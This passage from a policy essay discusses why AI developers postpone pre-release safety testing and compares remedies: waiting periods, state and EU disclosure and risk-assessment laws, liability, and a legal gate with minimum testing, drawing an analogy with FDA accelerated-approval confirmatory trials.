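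This proposal would work well against present bias because the waiting period starts when the developer files the hash. Filing a week late delays use of the model by a week, and the developer feels that loss soon. The auditor also decides on exceptions, so executives could not waive the rule when it became inconvenient. But the team could still leave most of its testing until the last few days of the wait, as students do with coursework.

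A rule that applies before internal use also covers the pre-release dangers METR described. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays its development and internal use.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that the public use each model for at least 90 days before it helps to build its successor. Patel argues that this would help developers improve alignment. However, it could also give them even more reason to shorten testing before release, because each week of tests would delay research as well as sales, unless a separate rule set a minimum length for the tests.

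### What the law requires before release

American state laws mostly require developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law lets them choose the tests and how long to spend on them.

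SB 53 partly solves the problem Laibson identified with private contracts, because the state's attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own published rules. The developer can still change the rules, but it has to publish the new version and justify the change. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The embarrassment of a public case would probably deter a large company more than the fine would.

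New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, no other state had required such audits. An annual audit comes too late to prevent a developer from postponing a particular test, but an auditor who saw the internal schedule would notice if the same test had been postponed before every launch.

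Anthropic supported all three laws, which The Decoder describes as transparency bills. By June 2026 Anthropic thought the laws were not enough, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to play a more substantial role.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to making release depend on a risk assessment. Developers that sign it agree to put a model on the market only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, and to report their assessment to the European Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, on which the code is based, is binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion at its recent rate of revenue. The main weakness is that developers make the first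 judgement about their own models.

Developers also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian law and the European code, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance document too. This separation helps regulators identify the legal promises, but a company may be able to drop a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without breaking any law.

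Amodei's proposed federal law would require much more. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would then test it, and the government could block its release or internal use. Lifland supports these proposals but expects disputes about which risks are acceptable, because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

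### Drug trials promised after approval

American drug regulation provides an example of letting companies sell a product before they finish testing it. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious illness based on early evidence, such as evidence that it shrinks tumours. In return, the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

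Many of these trials are late. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed 278 such approvals and found that 104 had unfinished trials, 35 of which were past their original completion date. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, went on sale in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until 2023.

A drug company that still has to run a trial after its drug is on sale has incentives similar to those of a developer that launches a model and intends to test it the following week. The company already earns revenue from the drug, the trial is expensive, and a bad result could end sales. Present bias would make the delay worse, but the trial could be late even without it. Patients also have less reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug.

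In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must also report on their progress every six months. The trial requirement makes a company start the work while it is still seeking approval, which should help most if starting is the hardest part. A present-biased company may still stall if the hardest part comes later, like the developer that completed a cheap first stage and then put off an expensive second one.

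A similar rule could apply to AI tests that take too long to finish before a launch. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to reserve computing power, hire the testers and build the datasets for a follow-up study. The rule would suit the fine-tuning tests that were missing from OpenAI's reports. The drug agency can take a drug off the market if the trial fails, but nobody can recall a model whose weights the public has downloaded, so developers should finish testing such models before release.

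### Which remedy suits which cause

The table shows how well each remedy would work if a single cause explained the delays.

| Remedy | Present bias | Little concern for outsiders | Competition | Too few testers | Optimistic planning | Avoiding results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own deadline | Only if it foresees the bias | No | Rarely | No | A little | No |
| Rising fines for late tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they bind rivals | Only if the company controls the shortage | Partly | Partly |
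| Liability for harm | Weakly, because it comes late | Yes | Partly | No | No | Only if not testing counts as negligence |
| A waiting period for every developer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, if it is long enough | No |
| A legal gate with a minimum test | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The launch slips instead | Yes |
| More money for outside testers | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

A self-imposed deadline is the natural remedy for a company that knows it has present bias, but it does little in most other cases. Liability is less effective against present bias and works best on a company that plans well but cares too little about outsiders. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that developers should remain liable for the harm they cause and that liability alone is not enough.

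A law that requires a safety evaluation before a model's release addresses more of the possible causes of postponement than other measures do. It ties the evaluation to release, which every developer wants soon. It also binds rivals equally and leaves a company nothing to gain from avoiding the results. To counter present bias, the law must set a minimum length or standard for the evaluation and have someone outside the company decide on exceptions. It should also require an evaluation before a developer uses a model widely inside the company.

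If tests are late because there are too few testers, a rule requiring tests before launch would delay launches. Large developers could pay to train more testers, and the delay would give them a reason to do so. Small developers might have to wait, so a government that imposed such a rule should also pay for more testing capacity.

A gate is also safer than a fixed date when a developer has a good reason to wait. In August 2026 OpenAI held back some tests of Astra because it could not yet run them securely. A law that required those tests by a fixed date would have forced OpenAI to either pay a fine or run dangerous tests without adequate security. Under a gate, it could have waited until its systems were secure, as long as it did not release the model before testing it.
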